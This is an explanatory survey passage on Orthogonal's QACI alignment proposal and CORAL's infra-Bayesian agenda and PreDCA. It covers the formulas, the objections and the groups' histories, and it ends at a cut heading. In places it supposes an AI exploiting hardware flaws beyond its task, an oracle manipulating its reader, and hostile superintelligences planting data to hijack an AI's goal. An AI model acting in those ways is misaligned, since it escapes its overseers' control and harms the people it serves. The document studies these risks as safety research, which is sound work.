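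QACI(α, γ*q*, ξ, *q*′)(π) = the total weight of Loc(α, Ω→α(γ*q*(*q*′)), Sign(π, *q*′), ξ).

Here γ*q* is the function that replaces the question. The formula replaces *q* with *q*′ and gives each answer the weight that its signed version has in the futures of the changed world.

### Weeks that add up to a long reflection

Leake suggests an interval of about a week. That is very little time to decide what a superintelligence should do, but the person doesn't have to finish, because the answer is a piece of mathematics that may contain another call to QACI. At the end of the week, the person can write, in effect, "use whatever I would have answered to the following question", and attach a file of notes.

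The next simulated person starts from the same moment in the same room and remembers nothing of the previous week. Progress can be passed on only through the notes, which can hold hundreds of megabytes, enough for books and software. The chain ends when someone returns an answer without requesting another week. Leake sees this as a way to implement coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's older idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

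The person can also treat mathematics as an oracle. One week's answer might specify a calculation that no real computer could complete and make its result part of the next week's question. The formula still defines that result, but the AI has to guess it.

The longer the chain, the more likely it is that an accident will break it. If each week has a 1 per cent chance of failing because the person falls ill or saves the wrong file, a chain of 1,000 weeks would succeed only about once in 23,000 tries. Leake proposes letting the person set up a network of calls, so that several copies work on each step and later ones can ignore a garbled reply. With three copies per step and only one good reply needed, the chain would succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time, assuming the copies fail independently. The extra copies wouldn't help with a mistake that the person would make every time.

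The formula also uses the same location for the question throughout the chain. In the eight-bit world, the right location had a 94 per cent share. If each call chose a location afresh, the chance that 50 calls would all choose the right one would be only about 5 per cent. Leake and Persson avoid this by passing γ*q* to the person's answer, which uses it for all further calls, so the chance of using the right location throughout the chain stays at 94 per cent.

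Leake expects a reasonable person to ask for a world in which people can keep reflecting and changing their minds, and to make permanent only the principles that protect this. She therefore doesn't think a fixed past user would lock in today's opinions. However, a user who asked for something narrower would get that instead.

### From answers to a score for each action

In earlier versions, the chain ended with a utility function, which rates whole worlds. In the 2023 formalisation, it ends with a scoring function *u*, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each action the AI could take. Leake and Persson didn't think a utility function would make the AI's guesses easier. Orthogonal also hoped that scoring actions would let a weaker AI return something modest, such as written advice on how to get through the most dangerous period.

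The formula still has to pick out our world from all the others, and it uses the two observations, μ₁ and μ₂, to do this. They might contain a copy of Wikipedia, a language model, the AI's own code and an explanation of the plan. The developers would make μ₁ before the question, and μ₂ after the question but before launching the AI. The formula searches for the question in the future of μ₁ and requires μ₂ to come later than the question, which places the person in the AI's past.

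All these searches can share the information in ξ. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to explain how to read a laptop's memory and 50 more to give a date and an address. Four searches would need 4,200 bits separately, but only 1,200 if they share the explanation. The formula therefore favours hypotheses in which the observations, the question and the answer are found in the same kind of place. Leake decided against letting the programs also share the observations, because they could then output a stored copy of Wikipedia without finding it anywhere.

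If the formula combines scoring functions by plain averaging, the final score of an action *a* is

Score(*a*) = Σ Ωα(α) · K⁻(ξ) · Loc(μ₁) · Loc(μ₂) · Loc(*q*) · Σ Normalize(QACI₀)(*u*) · *u*(*a*).

The outer sum runs over possible universes, shared information and blob locations, and the inner sum runs over scoring functions. QACI₀ is the opening call, with a question such as "return a good scoring of actions". It treats each answer as mathematics and drops any that doesn't produce a scoring function. In the eight-bit world, if the answer 10 means "1 for action X, 0 for action Y" and 01 means the reverse, X scores 0.94 and Y scores 0.06, so the AI should choose X.

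Normalize rescales the weights of the scoring functions for each question location so that they add up to one. Suppose the right location has a weight of 0.9, but its answers are hard to find and have a total weight of 0.01. A wrong location has a weight of 0.1, and its answers have a total weight of 0.5. Without rescaling, the wrong location would provide about 85 per cent of the result (0.05 against 0.009) instead of 10 per cent. Leake wanted this because the intervals might have to do complicated things, and a complicated answer shouldn't lose influence for being hard to find.

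The AI takes Score as input, returns one action and stops. The action could be a command that a computer runs. Leake expects the action to build and launch a better AI, so one may be enough. She also warns that the AI's only goal is to return a high-scoring action. Nothing in that goal stops it from doing damage in other ways while it searches, such as by exploiting a hardware flaw. Its makers would therefore have to isolate it very thoroughly.

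No computer can work out Score exactly, since it involves the history of every possible universe. Leake answers that people often make useful guesses about things they can't compute. In principle, predicting what someone in the next room is thinking about would mean computing the universe from the Big Bang onwards, yet you can guess that it's more likely to be his father than the Pope's uncle. The earlier *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* proposes approximating the result with something like logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. The comparison with everyday guessing makes it plausible that an AI could say something useful about the formula, but it is little evidence of how accurate the AI would be after a thousand simulated weeks, each of which depends on the one before.

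### When the formula finds the wrong blob

Leake distinguishes naive from adversarial errors in locating blobs. A naive error happens by accident, for instance when a program finds the right bits in a random place where they mean nothing. She hopes such errors will mostly cancel out. Suppose only 30 per cent of the weight is on the right location, where action X scores 1 and action Y scores 0. If the other 70 per cent is spread over many unrelated scoring functions that average 0.5 for each action, the right action, X, still wins by 0.65 to 0.35.

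In an adversarial error, another superintelligence, perhaps an alien one or one built later on Earth, has planted the blob so that the formula will find it. If it controls the same 70 per cent and gives Y the full score, Y wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Averaging doesn't protect against these errors, because they all push the result the same way.

The rough sketch already warned about this, because its formula could find question-answering users anywhere in the world, including the future. It proposed favouring users who come before the AI. The later requirements for μ₂ and for the earliest matching state serve the same purpose, since they should find a person's reply before an AI has had time to forge one. Leake and Persson also considered replacing the average with Rose, a bargaining method meant to make threats between scoring functions less effective, but marked this as uncertain.

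Leake invited readers to find errors in the mathematics. She wrote that she had no education in the subject and was doing the work because hardly anyone else would. One of her open questions, meant for physicists, is whether a distant superintelligence could generate every possible blob by brute force, including Orthogonal's, if every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds. Another is whether the person would have time to finish writing, since the counterfactual week takes place in a complete world with its own AI companies, and one of them might launch a dangerous system first.

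## Orthogonal: objections to QACI and what became of the group

The most serious objection to QACI is that planted data could make Orthogonal's formula point to the wrong person. An AI that calculated the formula perfectly would then still be dangerous, and a better AI would only follow the planted instructions more exactly. Forum readers also doubted that anyone could build such an AI, and asked whose judgment it would follow. Most of these other doubts would only delay the plan.

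### Planted data

Leake had already warned that another superintelligence could plant a copy of the random file and put its own reader in charge of it. The formula searches every possible universe and favours those with short descriptions, so this superintelligence wouldn't have to exist in ours. In *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, Leake called malignancy in the prior "a strong crux" of designing a goal.

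A copy might be easier to find than the original. To find the original file, a program has to specify one computer, on one planet, at a particular date. Beings who want the formula to find their copy would put it somewhere conspicuous. If describing the original's location takes 1,000 bits and describing the copy's takes 990, the copy gets about a million times as much weight, because each extra bit divides the weight by four. The beings would need a lot of computing to reproduce the file, and the formula gives less weight to later moments, but a moment that comes a million times later loses only as much weight as it would if its description were 20 bits longer.

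The safeguards in the formula don't prevent this. The preference for the earliest match only compares moments within a single universe, so it does nothing about the inhabitants of another. Leake and Persson wondered whether the person's answer should rate whole worlds instead of actions. The AI can change very little in a fake world run by somebody else, so it might then base its choice on the worlds where its action matters. They weren't sure this would help, and it probably wouldn't help much, since whoever plants the data also writes the rating and can make it depend heavily on the AI's action.

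One reader, who tried to restate QACI in simpler notation, supposed a 5 per cent chance that the answers come from a malign source. They suggested drawing one hypothesis at random and following its ratings, which would give a 95 per cent chance of a good result. Leake's formula averages the ratings across hypotheses, so the malign ones always have some influence.

Suppose the malign ratings have 5% of the weight. If the honest ratings are 0.90 for action X and 0.88 for action Y, and the malign ratings are 0 for X and 1 for Y, then Y has the higher weighted average, 0.886 to 0.855. But the malign ratings can decide the result only when the honest ratings of two actions are within about 0.05 of each other, and an action with an honest rating of zero would score at most 0.05. Drawing one source at random instead of averaging would give the malign source complete control one time in twenty. Neither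 method works if planted data has most of the weight.

Leake's fullest reply was to look for a different prior. *Epistemic states* describes a chatbot that, every second, prints its guess at what its user's long reflection would add to their conversation. This requires a model of the user, and a hostile program that imitates the user until it is time to attack would fit the conversation as well as an honest program would. Leake therefore proposed a prior over what the user believes, instead of over programs that might produce the user's words. She hoped that a plotter's beliefs would be much more complicated than those of someone who means what they say, and so would get less weight.

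For example, the user might give a probability of 0.95 that the Moon is smaller than the Earth, 0.95 that the Earth is smaller than the Sun, and 0.99 that "smaller than" is transitive. The AI could then infer that the user thinks the Moon is smaller than the Sun. A perfectly consistent user would have to give this a probability of at least 0.89. Real users aren't perfectly consistent, so Leake wanted the prior to pull their beliefs towards consistency without forcing it.

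She described the mathematics as mostly "pseudomath". She also noticed that if the prior favoured simple rules of inference, it might amount to weighting programs by their length again, which was the original problem. In the comments on *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, a reader asked whether the prior would collapse if the user was a poor judge of some important part of logic. Leake replied to another part of the comment, about infra-Bayesianism, CORAL's theory of judging each action by its worst case. She said she might have misunderstood the theory, but she feared that an AI using it would do nothing, because some hypothesis would predict disaster for any reasonable action.

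If nobody can find a prior that keeps planted data from dominating, QACI fails even with unlimited computing power.

### A goal that no computer can calculate

The same reader who proposed drawing a hypothesis at random doubted that the goal always has a definite value. The person's answer is a piece of mathematics and may refer to QACI itself. For a yes-or-no question, the person could write "the opposite of whatever QACI returns for this question". If QACI returns yes, it should return no, and vice versa. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences, so Orthogonal can't allow every mathematical expression as an answer.

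The reader suggested a series of QACIs, each able to refer only to earlier ones. This would restrict the person little, because a chain limited to a billion further weeks is still very long. The series would take some careful work to define, but that wouldn't undermine the plan.

Even a well-defined goal is no use unless the AI can estimate it. In a comment on carado's post about the theory of change, a reader argued that a good plan shouldn't depend on solving the hardest problem first. The reader said developers should be able to increase an AI's abilities gradually and stop as soon as it can end the immediate danger. A researcher from Orthogonal replied that a weaker AI could still offer written advice. Giving advice is a more modest action, but to tell good advice from bad, the AI still has to estimate what the person would say after a long reflection.

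Searching for the best action makes errors in these estimates more dangerous. Suppose the AI considers a million actions that are all really worth 0.3, and its estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.79, so that action will usually beat one that is really worth 0.7. An AI that accounted for how unreliable its estimates were could discount very high scores, so this is a reason to build it carefully rather than to give up. But a rough guess at the formula isn't good enough just because it is right on average.

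### An AI that accepts a formula

No known training method produces an AI that reliably pursues whatever formula its makers give it. Training needs feedback, and nobody can calculate the QACI score of even one action. Developers could train an AI on formulas they can calculate, but they would have to trust it to treat the QACI formula in the same way.

Leake was open about the gap. *Epistemic states* assumes a "magical" oracle that returns a high-scoring answer and does nothing else, such as manipulating whoever reads it. She had earlier replied that current AI could become a component of the new design, and that Orthogonal might eventually ask the large AI companies to join its effort. If someone later discovered how to build the oracle, this objection would only delay QACI. But Leake expected somebody to build a dangerous AI by accident soon, so a long delay would defeat her purpose.

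Some readers doubted that an AI with one fixed goal was the right thing to build. One said nobody had given enough reason to think generally capable systems would take this form. Another argued that the meaning of any goal can drift as an AI learns, and that even mathematicians disagree about the foundations of their subject. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because mathematicians who disagree about foundations still agree on what a given program prints, though it has more force when applied to a sum over infinitely many universes.

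Others thought no formula could capture morality. One critic wrote that their moral judgments relied on fuzzy recognition that simple mathematics couldn't express, so they would not trust an AI with a formula they wouldn't follow themselves. QACI avoids this difficulty because its formula only has to identify a person, who can use fuzzy judgment like anyone else.

One reader raised a harder question during a discussion of having a superintelligence assist a weaker AI that followed QACI. The superintelligence would have to be corrigible, meaning helpful and open to correction. If developers could build that, the reader asked, why not have it help people directly and leave out QACI, at least at first? Leake wanted a goal that would stay good after people could no longer correct the AI. But a corrigible assistant might be enough to get through the first dangerous years, and developers could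 observe how it behaved.

### One person's judgment

Orthogonal's researcher saw no problem in giving the person in the interval so much power, because the group wanted people to be able to carry out their values. But only one person, or a few, would get that power, and everyone else would have to hope that the choice was a good one.

One forum reader was 60 per cent confident that almost anyone, even Mao Zedong, would arrive at nearly the same values if they were rational enough. If that was wrong, the reader admitted, the only sure way to get the right values was to be the person chosen. The reader took some comfort in the likely candidates being alignment researchers, who tend to care about people everywhere, but a personal impression of one profession is weak support for that reassurance. Another critic pointed out that philosophers still disagree about how to act under moral uncertainty.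 Leake had listed this as a problem herself, but the critic could find no solution in her posts.

Leake's best reply was that the person doesn't have to settle any of these questions. The answer could favour actions that lead to a corrigible assistant, which would then help living people work out a better scheme. Choosing a good process is much easier than choosing a good future, though a selfish or confused person could still choose badly.

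The person who spends a week alone in a room reflecting on the question is in a strange position, because they can work out that they are in the counterfactual. In reality, the file always contains noise, never a readable question. They may also conclude that their world matters only for the file they save at the end of the week. Some people would work hard on the question, and others would go home to their families. Those who continue must trust notes from earlier versions of themselves that they can't remember being.

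Orthogonal could reduce these risks by choosing several people and preparing them well. The objection would rule out QACI only if no group could reflect in this way without going wrong.

### No rehearsal

A reader asked whether QACI was a form of iterated distillation and amplification. In that older proposal, people use AI assistants to make better decisions, train a new AI to imitate the result, and repeat the process with the stronger assistant. Leake said she didn't know the proposal well enough to answer, but she explained why QACI puts all its repetition inside the counterfactual. She expected an AI company to kill everyone before people could finish the work in the real world, whereas the person in QACI can take as many weeks as they like.

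This gives the person time but leaves the developers less time to catch mistakes. With iterated amplification, the developers could examine each new assistant and stop if it got worse. With QACI, they might discover a mistake in the formula only after the AI had taken its single action.

Parts of the plan are easier to test than the whole. Researchers could put short random strings into simulated computers and check whether the simplest programs find them in memory or somewhere meaningless. Volunteers could try to solve a hard problem in shifts, communicating only through notes. Failure in either test would be informative, but success would provide little evidence about planted data, because nobody can simulate every universe that might contain some. A sound formula would still work without a full test, but its makers would have little more than the mathematics to rely on.

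Few outsiders checked the mathematics either. Commenting on Leake and Persson's formalisation, one reader complained that the post contained a lot of mathematics but little explanation of what it was trying to do, and never said what QACI stood for. Another reader made flashcards to help people learn the formalisation, and reported that someone had found them easier to understand than the post.

### What became of Orthogonal

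Leake announced Orthogonal in spring 2023 as a European non-profit. She already had money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for research on risks from AI. She said that several researchers intended to work with her full time and several more were considering it. If funding allowed, she also wanted to hire people for other work in agent foundations and run a fellowship in which newcomers would work alongside the group to see if they fitted in. She expected significant progress within "months to years".

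The group planned to be careful about publishing anything that could help others build more capable AI. It modeled its internal information sharing on the policy of the AI company Conjecture. For outsiders, the announcement proposed unlisted posts, which anyone with the link can read. The stricter version on Leake's donation page proposes locked posts.

The announcement got a friendly but small response. One reader regretted how few people had commented and thought the research was hard to discuss without a lot of preparation. Another had dismissed Orthogonal at first, expecting it to reach the same dead end as MIRI. After reading more, they still gave the group a fairly low chance of making a difference but found enough new in its ideas to donate $15,000.

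carado published the theory of change on 5 May 2023, and the formalisation with Persson followed later that year. Leake then told a reader that she might soon publish a second version of QACI. It would identify the user as whoever was interacting with the AI's computer, so the formula would no longer have to find a random file. The chatbot in *Epistemic states* works in much this way, but Leake presented it as a setting for her new prior rather than as a finished successor.

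Leake also continued to defend her approach in forum comments. On the EA Forum, she argued that an aligned AI powerful enough to shape the whole future would notice and counter forces that might push the world off course. She still thought alignment was very likely hard, in which case people would need her plan. In 2023 she had expected governance to buy a few years at most. In an undated comment on donations, she wrote that money would do more good with groups like PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, than invested in the chipmaker Nvidia, even if the investor planned to donate the profits to PauseAI later. This comment doesn't show that she had given up on formal goals.

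In April 2026, *Epistemic states* was still carado's newest post on LessWrong. In March 2026, Orthogonal's donation page still carried the 2023 announcement, named Ashgro Inc as the group's host and listed two donors. There seems to be no public record of Orthogonal doing research in 2026, of the fellowship taking place, or of a decision to close. According to *the QACI alignment plan*, an index of the group's research, it published mainly on its own website and discussed its work on Discord, so it may have done more than its forum posts show.

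## CORAL: a theory of learning for agents smaller than their world

Leake borrowed from Vanessa Kosoy the idea of tying an AI's goal to somebody in its past. Kosoy herself has worked mostly on the more basic problem of how an agent can learn to act well in a world far too large for it to model. Her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), consists of her and Alex Appel, who also publishes as Diffractor. According to episode 14 of Filan's podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy worked in software engineering for more than 15 years and turned to alignment in about 2015.

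CORAL works on the learning-theoretic agenda, which Kosoy first described in 2018. Learning theory is the part of computer science that proves how well an algorithm can do with a given amount of data. Kosoy wants to extend it to agents in general, and eventually to prove that a well-defined class of agents learn to act well and have goals that match those of a particular person. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) compares this to cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure replaces a long chain of doubtful steps with a list of assumptions that people can check, although it doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

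She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, updates on what it observes and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Its reward depends only on its own observations, whereas people care about things they will never see, such as how many strangers have malaria.

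Kosoy thinks every basic gap of this kind matters for safety. She argues that an AI lacking some aspect of intelligent agency is probably too weak to protect humanity, and that an AI with an aspect nobody understands is probably misaligned. The second claim is debatable, since developers might test a system well enough to rely on it without a full theory. But her argument explains why so much of her agenda has no obvious connection with AI risk.

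### When every hypothesis is wrong

In the earlier example of two letter-printing machines, the observer knows that machine A prints X nine times in ten and machine B three times in ten. Suppose the real machine is neither and prints X six times in ten. After 100 letters, 60 of them Xs, Bayesian updating makes B about 150,000 times as probable as A, so the observer is practically certain that the machine is B, which is false. They give Y a probability of 0.7, so they expect a one-dollar bet on Y at even odds to earn 40 cents on average, but on average it loses 20 cents. Further letters only make the observer more confident.

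Learning theorists call this setting non-realizable, meaning that the truth isn't among the hypotheses. A third machine would fix the example, but an agent in the physical world can't add enough hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an exact description of the world would need an astronomical number of states, and that the world's behaviour is far too complex for an agent inside it to compute. Other agents make this worse. If Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulation, neither simulation ever finishes.

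The forum writer Pathak accepts that a learner can't simulate something more complex than itself, but isn't sure when learning requires an exact simulation. This is a fair doubt, because a sailor can learn the tides without modelling every drop of water. Appel and Kosoy answer that the usual guarantees for approximate models require the approximation to be good everywhere, while realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions, as a tide table would in a tsunami.

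### Ellsberg's urn

Kosoy and Appel's alternative is infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent reasons with a set of probability distributions and judges each action by its worst case in the set. A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg shows how the rule works. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You bet on a colour and win if someone draws a ball of that colour.

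The set contains one distribution for every possible mix, so the probability of black can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Worst chance of winning | Best chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If *K* is the set of distributions, the rule is to choose the action *a* with the largest value of

min E[reward | *a*], taken over all distributions in *K*.

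It therefore picks red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Many people make the same two choices, but no Bayesian can have both as strict preferences. The first implies that the probability of black is below 1/3, and the second that it is above 1/3.

Tossing a coin can also help under this rule. Betting only on black or only on yellow has a worst case of 0, but if you choose between them by tossing a fair coin, you win with probability 1/3 whatever the mix.

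In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) uses a version with two urns, where people usually value a bet more highly if they know what the urn contains. This preference isn't necessarily wise. Kosoy is mainly drawn to sets because they let an agent describe the parts of the world it understands and leave the rest open.

One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one district drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The city can learn the total number of trips, but not how many will go to each place, which depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. If both roads have 30 seconds of red and 30 of green, drivers wait 7.5 seconds on average on either road. If the beach road has 20 seconds of red and 40 of green, and the cinema road has the reverse, the average waits are 3.3 seconds for the beach and 13.3 for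 the cinema. The even setting has the better worst case, because under the uneven one everyone might go to the cinema and wait 13.3 seconds on average.

Learning from evidence is harder with sets of distributions than with single distributions. Suppose you have bet on "black or yellow", and before you see the ball, someone tells you that it isn't yellow and lets you switch to "red or yellow". If you update each distribution separately, the probability of black now lies between 0 and 2/3 and that of red between 1/3 and 1, so you switch under the worst-case rule. But if you always switch when told the ball isn't yellow, you win only with red or yellow. Before you learn anything about the ball, the worst-case probability of winning that way is 1/3, compared with 2/3 if you never switch.

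Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by still counting what you would have won if the ball had been yellow. If *b* is the original probability of black, the original probability of yellow was 2/3 − *b*. Staying with black is then worth *b* + (2/3 − *b*) = 2/3 for every mix. Switching to red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − *b*), which falls to 1/3 when all 60 balls are black, so you keep to your plan. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule, which Kosoy and Appel restated in different mathematical language. Counting the winnings from yellow requires objects more general than sets of distributions, which Kosoy and Appel call infradistributions.

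### How much it costs to learn

An agent with only one set can't count on doing better than that set's worst case. Infra-Bayesian agents have many hypotheses, each with its own sets, and learn which hypotheses hold. For example, someone might refill the urn before every draw, always with 30 red balls and at least 45 black ones, but otherwise vary the mix unpredictably. The hypothesis "at least 45 are black" is then true, and under it a bet on black has at least a 1/2 chance of winning. The agent can profit from this without ever knowing the exact mix.

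Regret measures what the agent loses while it is still learning. For a hypothesis *M*, let V(*M*) be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew that *M* was true. Over *T* rounds,

Regret(*M*, *T*) = max [*T* · V(*M*) − expected total reward],

where the maximum runs over all environments that fit *M*. With the refilled urn, V(*M*) is 1/2, so the benchmark for 900 rounds is 450 wins. An agent that wins 430 times on average in the least favourable environment has a regret of 20. One that always bets on red wins 300 times and has a regret of 150.

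Appel and Kosoy considered an agent that repeats a task of *H* steps, with *S* possible states and *A* possible actions. They proved that some algorithm can keep the agent's regret after *T* repetitions to at most about *H*√(*S*³*AT*), leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Total regret therefore grows no faster than the square root of the number of repetitions, so the average regret per repetition approaches zero. The agent eventually does at least about as well as if it had known the true hypothesis from the start.

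The previous bound for this problem grew faster, with *T* to the power of 2/3. Between a thousand repetitions and a million, the old bound increases 100-fold and the new one 32-fold. But the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. For a task with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, it becomes better than the old one only after about 400 million repetitions, if the omitted factors are equal.

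Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient. They proved that an agent can learn given enough data, but not that a real computer could do the calculations in a reasonable time. This is a considerable gap because the theory is meant for agents with limited computing power.

### Which computations the universe runs

Most models of agents describe the world as a series of observations that follow from the agent's actions. Physicists instead look for equations that govern particles and fields, which can be simple, while equations for the colours on one person's retina would be very complicated. Kosoy argues that an agent like AIXI, which looks for the simplest account of its own observations, treats itself as having a special place in the universe. It may then take too seriously the idea that someone is simulating the world for its benefit. This is similar to the problem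 of planted data in Orthogonal's QACI.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose agents whose hypotheses jointly cover physical states and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs. Intuitively, the universe runs a computation if a different result would have made the physical world different. Suppose a calculator shows 391 as the product of 17 and 23. If the product had been 401, the calculator would have shown 401, but a stone next to it would have been the same. The calculator is therefore running the multiplication and the stone isn't.

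An agent that is certain the result is 391 can't make this comparison, because it considers no other result possible. With ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the bridge transform implies more or less that every program is always running. The theory therefore needs sets of distributions that leave the results of computations open.

A physicalist agent can locate itself by finding where the universe runs the agent's program. Its goals can concern what the universe computes as well as what the agent sees. If minds are computations, these goals can include whether other people exist and what happens to them. But the original theory had a strange restriction, which Kosoy called the monotonicity principle. An agent could count the running of a computation as good but not as bad, so it could want happy minds to exist but could not object to tormented ones. Kosoy later described this as by far the biggest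 problem with the theory and sketched a solution in a short post.

### PreDCA

PreDCA, which Kosoy has renamed Physicalist Superimitation, is her proposal for using this theory to align an AI. QACI depends on what a person would write in answer to a question, while PreDCA would infer a person's goals from the program that the person's mind runs. In its simplest form, the AI does the following for each hypothesis about the universe:

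1. It finds all the agents among the computations the universe runs.
2. It identifies the user, and discards the hypothesis if there isn't exactly one.
3. It infers the user's utility function.

It then chooses the course of action with the highest expected utility, using the goals of whichever user each hypothesis contains.

The first and third steps need a way to measure how well a goal explains behaviour. Kosoy's measure scores a goal by how unusually well the agent pursues it, minus the length of the goal's description. As a simplified example, suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe everything a person would do. One goal takes 100 bits to describe, and a program drawn from a simplicity prior has a 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ chance of serving it as well as the person does. That goal scores 400 − 100 = 300. A contrived goal, "do exactly what this person does", fits perfectly but takes about 1,000 bits to describe,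 so it scores about zero. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that any behaviour maximises some utility function. It is unclear whether the right goal would score highest for a forgetful, inconsistent human, and nobody can yet calculate the measure for one.

Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with one person. The person can see everything the AI writes, and the AI watches the person through a camera. The AI can identify this person as its user because no other agent is in such a short loop of cause and effect with it at that moment. It takes its goals from what the user wanted before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

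Kosoy also needs the AI and the user to have similar beliefs about the world. She conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar conclusions if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Suppose somebody simulates the AI's surroundings to deceive it. The AI watches the user closely, so the simulation has to include the user too. A physicalist user would then take the possibility of being simulated about as seriously as the AI does. But a crude copy of the user might be enough to fool the AI. Kosoy suggests that the AI could count such copies as users.

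This is an outline of a proof that Kosoy hopes to write. She calls PreDCA informal and says the case for a theory of agents is much stronger than the case for this proposal. She has also answered the objection, familiar from ACS's work, that a person consists of parts with different goals. She prefers to start with the simplest model and suspects that the parts may cooperate well enough to behave like a single agent. She adds that to call an AI "aligned", we must assume that people have more or less definite values. That is true, but values can be definite enough to rule out catastrophe without fitting a single utility function, as the example of the three parts whose votes formed a cycle showed.

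### Two researchers and their recent papers

CORAL's work used to be part of ALTER, a non-profit in Israel. In mid-2025 ALTER reported that Kosoy's team had become a separate organisation, though ALTER still gave it some administrative support. Appel had just presented a paper at the learning theory conference COLT 2025, and a paper based on Kosoy's thesis was due to appear in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Gergely Szűcs, who had applied infra-Bayesian physicalism to quantum mechanics, left the team to pursue interests outside mathematics and alignment.

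*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), a preprint from June, studies learners that may give several answers at once. A weather forecaster, for instance, might predict "rain or snow". The forecast is correct if one of the two happens and the true hypothesis allowed both, so the forecaster can't just list every kind of weather. Kosoy proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the lowest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over *N* rounds is a constant, about √*N*, or *N*, depending on the hypothesis class. The result concerns predictions, but an agent also has to act.

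Kosoy connects the preprint with her search for a "frugal compositional language", which would let an agent build large models of the world from simple parts and still find good plans quickly. In an update to her overview of the agenda, she described the problem as still very much open. It remains one of CORAL's three priorities, according to Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an unsuccessful appeal for money to hire a third researcher. Another is metacognitive agents, which can run programs and learn from the results, much as people work things out on paper. The third is how several agents can learn to deal with one another when none can fully model the rest.

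Kosoy considers the shortage of competent researchers the main bottleneck, and she has looked for them through the PIBBSS fellowship. She mentored Matthias Mayer there in 2025 and advertised for more fellows in January 2026. Applicants needed a strong mathematical background and experience proving original theorems. A typical project explained an existing idea from the agenda in more detail or with more rigour. The best fellows might then get a paid post at CORAL. The explanations could be as useful as the recruits, since by Kosoy's reported estimate only three people in the world fully understand her and Appel's original posts on infra-Bayesianism.

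### Caution, neural networks and time

In the same advertisement, Kosoy called the agenda "our last best chance for solving the technical alignment problem". She argued that even successful governance would only give researchers more time, which they would still have to put to use. She thought other agendas were useful mostly where people could combine them with hers.

An agent that makes worst-case choices assumes the worst only about what it has no way to learn. It weighs many hypotheses, one of which may be that a sudden stroke in the next few seconds is very unlikely. Once the agent has learned this, it can plan accordingly. Some readers think worst-case choice would make an agent too timid, and Leake fears an AI that does nothing, but that fear rests on a misunderstanding of how the theory treats hypotheses.

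An agent can meet the regret guarantee and still do much worse than if it had made the same bet every time. Suppose the urn contains 60 black balls in nine draws out of ten and none in the rest, in an order that none of the agent's hypotheses captures. Always betting on black would win 60 per cent of the time, but an agent that bets on red and wins 33 per cent still satisfies the guarantee. Appel and Kosoy use this weaker benchmark because, for some families of tasks, every algorithm's regret against the best fixed choice grows exponentially with the length of the task. Kosoy has conjectured that the worst-case rule follows from a set of axioms, and a proof would be a better defence of the rule than convenience.

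The theorems also allow too little caution in one respect. To achieve low regret, an agent has to try things out, which is safe only if it can recover from mistakes. If one of two buttons destroys the agent and nothing indicates which, no algorithm can guarantee low regret. Kosoy lists such traps among her unsolved problems. One idea is to start the agent with actions that people know are safe and let it use them to discover others, but she expects that with realistic hypotheses the agent could only approximately establish that the new actions are safe.

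CORAL's distance from neural networks is a more serious weakness. Its bounds cover tasks with a short list of states or simple linear structure, and nobody has shown that a language model reasons with anything like an infradistribution. The first dangerous AI systems may not be coherent enough for a theory of ideal agents to describe them well. Kosoy replies that theory is useful even without exact calculations, just as knowing what heat and temperature are helps engineers think more clearly about engines.

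She also thinks transformers may already learn roughly as an agent should under her theory, but she gives deep learning a low priority because many academics already study it and a breakthrough could make AI more capable. These are good reasons for a group of two, but they leave people who aren't working on her agenda to connect the theory to real systems, which is what a developer would need most. CORAL hopes that its work on compositional learning will either explain why deep learning generalises or produce rival algorithms with strong guarantees. As with Simplex's theory, it is unclear who would use such algorithms first.

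The hardest objection for Kosoy to answer is that her agenda may take too long. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that it would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time, and she ended her overview by hoping to see her readers in 2028. She plans to use CORAL to solve the basic problems first, then prove results about an unrealistic toy version of PreDCA, and then make its assumptions more realistic. Even the more realistic version could conceivably be built only in a utopian scenario, for example if all other AI progress stopped for a hundred years. Adapting it for actual use would come after that.

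AI systems that do research might speed this up. One reviewer of Kosoy's overview wrote that few people are thinking about what large numbers of automated alignment researchers should work on, and suggested that they solve her problems. Another preferred agendas that rely on automation from the start. Kosoy's open problems suit automation better than most, because a computer can check a formal proof. But it can't check whether a definition of "agent" or "user" captures what people mean by the word, and much of CORAL's remaining work is finding definitions that do.

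## Where the money comes from

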